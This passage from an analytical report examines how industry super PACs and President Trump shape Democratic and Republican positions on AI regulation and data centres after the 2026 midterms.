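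House Democrats set up a commission to write an AI plan. According to *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026), the commission's members had received unusually large financial support from industry super PACs. This could have happened without any bargain, because party leaders want members who know the subject and get on with the industry, and a super PAC looking for allies would choose many of the same people. Still, members with the industry's support have something to lose if the plan is strict.

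In September Rothschild said Democrats were stressing the urgency of AI but had no unified plan. They still lacked one after winning Congress. A week after the election, Mamo was asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears of AI and said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He also opposed a national ban on data centres because some places want the economic development. Days later, a Democratic group began working on ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election (ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)).

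The party therefore came out of the midterms with a majority but no agreed position on a popular cause. Fear of the industry may have contributed, but so did disagreement between members who want to stop new data centres and members whose constituents want the jobs.

### The Republicans

Republicans who criticise AI have to worry about the president as well as the industry. Trump favours rapid development, and in September he was attacking so-called doomers online. Rothschild found other Republicans' views more nuanced. Several Republican governors had opposed the attempt to override state AI laws, and Fiefia stayed publicly defiant on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop his bill.

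Supporting both parties gives a super PAC influence with each, but it also gives each a reason to distrust it. The White House disliked Leading the Future almost from the start because the network planned to support both parties. The network had not consulted the White House before its launch, and one of its leaders had been a top aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. In NBC News' *'Slap in the face'*, officials complained that its money could help Democrats win back Congress, and they threatened some of its donors. About six months later, the 14 groups were urging Democrats to disavow the same network because of its ties to Trump.

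Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit supported by the White House adviser David Sacks, was already planning an alternative for Trump's supporters. It would score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose, Axios reported in April. One weakness of the attack on Bores was that it left other politicians unsure what had provoked it. With a public score, as with the crypto industry's grades, a Republican would know exactly what to change. Punishment would also depend on loyalty to the president's programme, so a Republican who supported AI safety rules could expect to lose points even if the industry could accept the rules.

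Republicans could draw different conclusions from the midterms. Buchanan's poll suggests that AI regulation did not lose them Congress, so they have little reason to break with Trump over it. The data centre votes went against development in Republican areas too, which gives members from those areas a reason to oppose particular projects without saying anything about AI models.

Trump can damage a Republican by endorsing her opponent, and he loses nothing by doing so, so his threats are easier to believe than a super PAC's. But he leaves office in January 2029. As that date approaches, Republicans planning long careers will have less reason to fear him, and the industry will have to rely more on its own money to deter them from campaigning on AI regulation.
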